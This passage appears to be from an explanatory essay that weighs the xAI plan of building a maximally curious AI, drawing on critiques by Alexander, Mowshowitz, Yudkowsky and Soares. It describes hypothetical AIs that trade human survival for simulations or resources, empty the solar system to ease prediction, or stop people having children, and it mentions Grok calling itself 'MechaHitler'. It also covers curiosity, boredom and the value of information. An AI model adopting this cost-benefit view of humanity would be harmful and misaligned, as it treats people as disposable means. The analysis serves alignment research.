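Scott Alexander replied to the original plan in his Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He pointed out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also lose interest in human flourishing after observing it. Scientists have occasionally made colonies of very happy rats, but they went back to less pleasant experiments once they had seen what happened.

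Alexander also doubted that a curious AI would need living people. He predicted that it would scan everyone, run simulations that need little compute to learn the general principles of intelligent life, and then use the Earth's atoms for something else.

Musk compares people with rocks. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that an AI would compare them with everything else it could do with the same resources. Suppose it can choose only one of these:

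| Option | Value of what it learns | Value of the resources used | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave bare rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep humanity | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Scan people and run simulations | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Humanity is worth more than rock here, and the AI learns most by keeping it, but simulations have a higher net value. Musk's best defence is that keeping people would take few resources, which he argues in his remark about the extra robots. If keeping humanity used resources worth only 0.5, its net value would be 9.5 and the AI would choose it. His defence also requires that living people could teach the AI something it couldn't learn from simulations, and he says much less about that.

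The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Musk why the AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that it would want variety as well as numbers, and that many copies of one robot are dull. Mowshowitz replies that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another.

Understanding the universe is also a different aim from keeping it interesting. Mowshowitz notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". In a similar example from Alexander, an AI that seemed curious in training actually wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could be certain of this if it emptied the solar system. Like the prediction-seeking agent that used a delusion box to feed itself an easy sequence, it would make prediction easier by reducing what there is to predict. An AI that instead wanted things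 that were hard to predict might replace people with random noise.

Alexander's other main objection was that nobody knows how to build a maximally curious AI. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might explore jungles and distant moons during training, then stop people from having children because children would complicate the world. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* concludes that maximal curiosity would be about as hard to instil as good values.

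Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, think xAI has already run into this difficulty. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* describes how xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after the company had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. This is evidence that instructions can have unintended effects, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even an AI that valued truth most would be deadly, because it could produce more truths by using its resources for something other than keeping people happy and free.

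### Doing the work of curiosity

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues against the stronger claim that intelligence itself brings curiosity. A trait is convergent if minds with many different goals would all tend to acquire it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence would investigate things, since it might otherwise miss facts it needed. But it could do so without enjoying discovery, by estimating how useful each piece of information would be and looking for whatever was worth the effort.

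Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI could still make discoveries nobody could foresee. A person who digs in an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity may find buried treasure, and they say an AI could learn from cases like this that digging sometimes turns up something valuable. It might then adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawking noises, and of checking odd patches of ground when that took little effort.

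Suppose that one in every thousand odd patches of ground hides treasure worth 500, so digging up a patch yields 0.5 on average. An AI that wants only treasure will dig if digging uses resources worth less than 0.5. If it also had a taste for discovery worth 1 per dig, it would dig whenever the resources were worth less than 1.5. The taste makes no difference below 0.5, because the AI would have dug anyway. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the taste makes the AI use up more than it finds on average. An AI that calculates well and wants only treasure therefore has no reason to give itself the taste. Yudkowsky and Soares compare doing so to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors, which wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries.

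Pointing out how pleasant curiosity is wouldn't persuade it either. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It correctly predicts that it would enjoy being curious and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that there would then be fewer cubes, so it declines. A person would refuse a pill that made her obsessed with titanium cubes for a similar reason, even though she would be glad afterwards that she had taken it.

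This argument is convincing about an AI that starts without a taste for discovery, but some AIs might start with one. Evolution made people enjoy discovery because discovery was useful, and training might do something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely use calculation in place of curiosity, but they don't rule out one that enjoys discovery. They are more confident that a superintelligence won't care about the particular human kind of curiosity.

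They also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. That would make sense if the drive were only a means to something else. But an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep that value as the other AI had to keep wanting cubes.

### One galaxy of cheesecake

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to boredom. Exploring can be worthwhile even for a mind that never gets bored, as it was for AIXI when it had an untried option and enough rounds left. Such a mind wouldn't necessarily keep doing the same thing, although people expect it to.

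Their example is a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake once. When further improvement would be negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

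One galaxy is such a small share that using it to explore is worthwhile if this improves the cheesecake in the others by even one part in a billion. The AI gives up less than a galaxy's worth of cheesecake, because the experimental ones also count towards the total. Repeating the same cheesecake makes sense given what the AI wants, since the example assumes that its tastes don't change and that it values its billionth identical cheesecake as much as its first. An equally intelligent AI that valued repeated cheesecakes less would keep changing the recipe.

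With foreknowledge, the same AI would know the best recipe from the start, so it would skip the exploration and begin repeating that recipe a million years earlier. Better prediction makes its life more monotonous, unless it wants variety for its own sake.

Yudkowsky had made the argument in a 2009 essay in praise of boredom. He described human boredom as a desire for a steady supply of moderately new things. Playing one level of a video game forever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time, but nobody minds that breathing is repetitive. Evolution gave people this desire because it made them explore, and they now value novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control. An AI that wanted only paperclips would at first put a lot of effort into finding better ways to make them, then less as the improvements got smaller.

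Yudkowsky listed boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities whose loss would take away most of the future's value. He was worried because he thought an AI wouldn't acquire boredom just by being intelligent.

A critic replied that boredom is a widely useful instrumental drive, because anything that searches a large space efficiently will avoid going over the same ground and so behave as if it were bored. On this view, the paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has exhausted the search. This accurately describes how good searchers behave, including the cheesecake eater during its first million years. The two sides disagree about how soon the useful discoveries run out. In a world with more regularities than the AI could ever learn, or with rivals who kept changing their strategies, the search might go on indefinitely. But the AI would still be looking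 for better paperclip methods, and its experiments could vary endlessly without anyone living a varied life.

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have argued that searching for novelty sometimes finds better solutions than aiming at an objective, because pursuing the objective directly can lead to a dead end. An AI that understood this would have a reason to search for novelty whenever that worked better, even if it didn't value novelty for its own sake.

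### Keeping people while there is something to learn

An AI that is still learning can have an instrumental reason to keep humanity. Suppose that studying people is worth 100 to it in the first century and half as much in each century after that, while keeping them uses resources worth 1 each century. The seventh century of study is worth about 1.6 and the eighth about 0.8, so the AI stops keeping them after seven centuries.

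But extinction is irreversible, so an AI that isn't sure what it will need to know should be more cautious than this. If it thinks that in each later century there is a 2% chance of facing a question worth 100 that only living people could help it answer, keeping them is worth 2 a century, and the AI still gives up only 1 to do so. Musk's conclusion then follows from the AI's uncertainty, even if the AI has no taste for novelty. This reason for keeping people weakens as the AI improves its records and simulations, since fewer questions would require living people.

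An AI with foreknowledge would have no such reason, because it would already know whether the question would arise and what the answer was. But if it knew only the exact probability of everything people might do next, it could still gain by finding out what they actually did.

| What the AI wants | While it is still learning | With foreknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Studies people while it expects to learn something useful | Has no reason to study them |
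| To learn, for its own sake | Studies people while there is something to learn | Has nothing left to learn |
| A varied world | May keep people as part of the variety | The same |
| Human flourishing | Keeps people and looks after them | The same |

The curious AI that Musk proposes would want to see how humanity develops. The better it could predict this, the less it would learn by watching, and the less reason its curiosity would give it to protect people.

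A taste for variety doesn't have this weakness, because an AI could enjoy a varied world that it had foreseen in every detail, as a diner can enjoy a new dish she knew was coming. But an AI with this taste might not favour people for long. Alexander asks whether sentient lizard-people would start to sound more interesting after a thousand years of studying humans. If the AI wants things it has never met before, people would no longer satisfy that want once it had met them. Being a good predictor doesn't give an AI a taste for variety, since the cheesecake eater could predict the world just as well as an AI that had one.

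### The ideal agent as a yardstick

No real AI has foreknowledge or unlimited time to think. Ideal agents can still be useful to researchers, much as Howard's clairvoyant helped set an upper limit on what to pay for a survey.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use an ideal agent to judge explanations of what AI models do. In their medical example, a doctor uses a patient's chest X-ray and a computer's estimate of the risk of disease to decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Using real hospital data, they estimate that an ideal Bayesian agent would do about 0.12 (roughly 25%) better with the patient's information than without it. No doctor with the same information can do better on average than the ideal agent. If this improvement had been close to zero, designing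 explanations for the decision would have had little point.

An explanation might highlight the parts of the X-ray that most affected the risk estimate. Guo and colleagues prove that it would be worth nothing to the ideal agent, because the computer produced it entirely from information the agent already has. But it might help a doctor who had overlooked something:

| | Without the explanation | With it | Value of the explanation |
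|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| A doctor (invented figures) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

The doctor therefore can't score higher than the ideal agent, but she can gain more from the explanation than it does. Similarly, a manual of chess openings is worth a good deal to everyone except a perfect player, who gains nothing from it.

Guo and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the possible improvement people miss when they decide unaided, and how much their decisions improve when they get the explanation. The second measure requires an experiment. They cite a review of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help, which found that explanations didn't significantly improve the decisions.

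The value of information could also be used to train a machine to look at the right things. In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) describe a robot replacing a control board in an unfamiliar appliance. It has to see where the cables go before it unplugs them, but it doesn't use that observation until it reconnects them hundreds of steps later. They propose estimating how much better the later decision is with the observation than without it, and crediting the earlier act of looking accordingly.

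Strauss and colleagues use the value of the information to set a minimum on the robot's estimate of how much looking will help with its task. This differs from giving the robot a bonus for looking, which would change what it was trying to achieve and might count the same benefit twice. They prove that the minimum wouldn't exceed the true value if all the quantities were exact, but they haven't yet implemented or tested it.

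They use the same quantity to decide which memories the robot should retrieve. It should choose the set M that maximises

$$\text{value of the information in } M \;-\; C \times (\text{number of memories in } M)$$

where C is the cost of retrieving one memory. If one memory would improve the next decision by 8 and another by 0.5, and C is 1, the robot should retrieve only the first. For an ideal agent C is zero, so it can use everything it remembers. A robot that left the second memory alone might look forgetful or uninterested to someone who assumed that retrieval was free.

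The same mistake can make a machine look more curious than it is. Suppose a quarter of unusual patches of ground hide something worth 1, and digging up a patch takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.2. An AI that could identify the good patches without effort would dig only those, for an average gain of 0.2 across all patches, compared with 0.05 if it dug everywhere. But if identifying them took effort equivalent to a loss of more than 0.15 per patch, digging everywhere would be better. An observer who overlooked that effort would see the AI digging up worthless ground and might conclude that it loved discovery.

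Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI can follow a rule like "always dig" without enjoying it. This is true if the AI chose the rule because digging is useful. If training instilled the habit, the AI might have come to value digging for its own sake. The two AIs would dig in the same places until digging stopped being useful, and then only the one that valued it for its own sake would continue.
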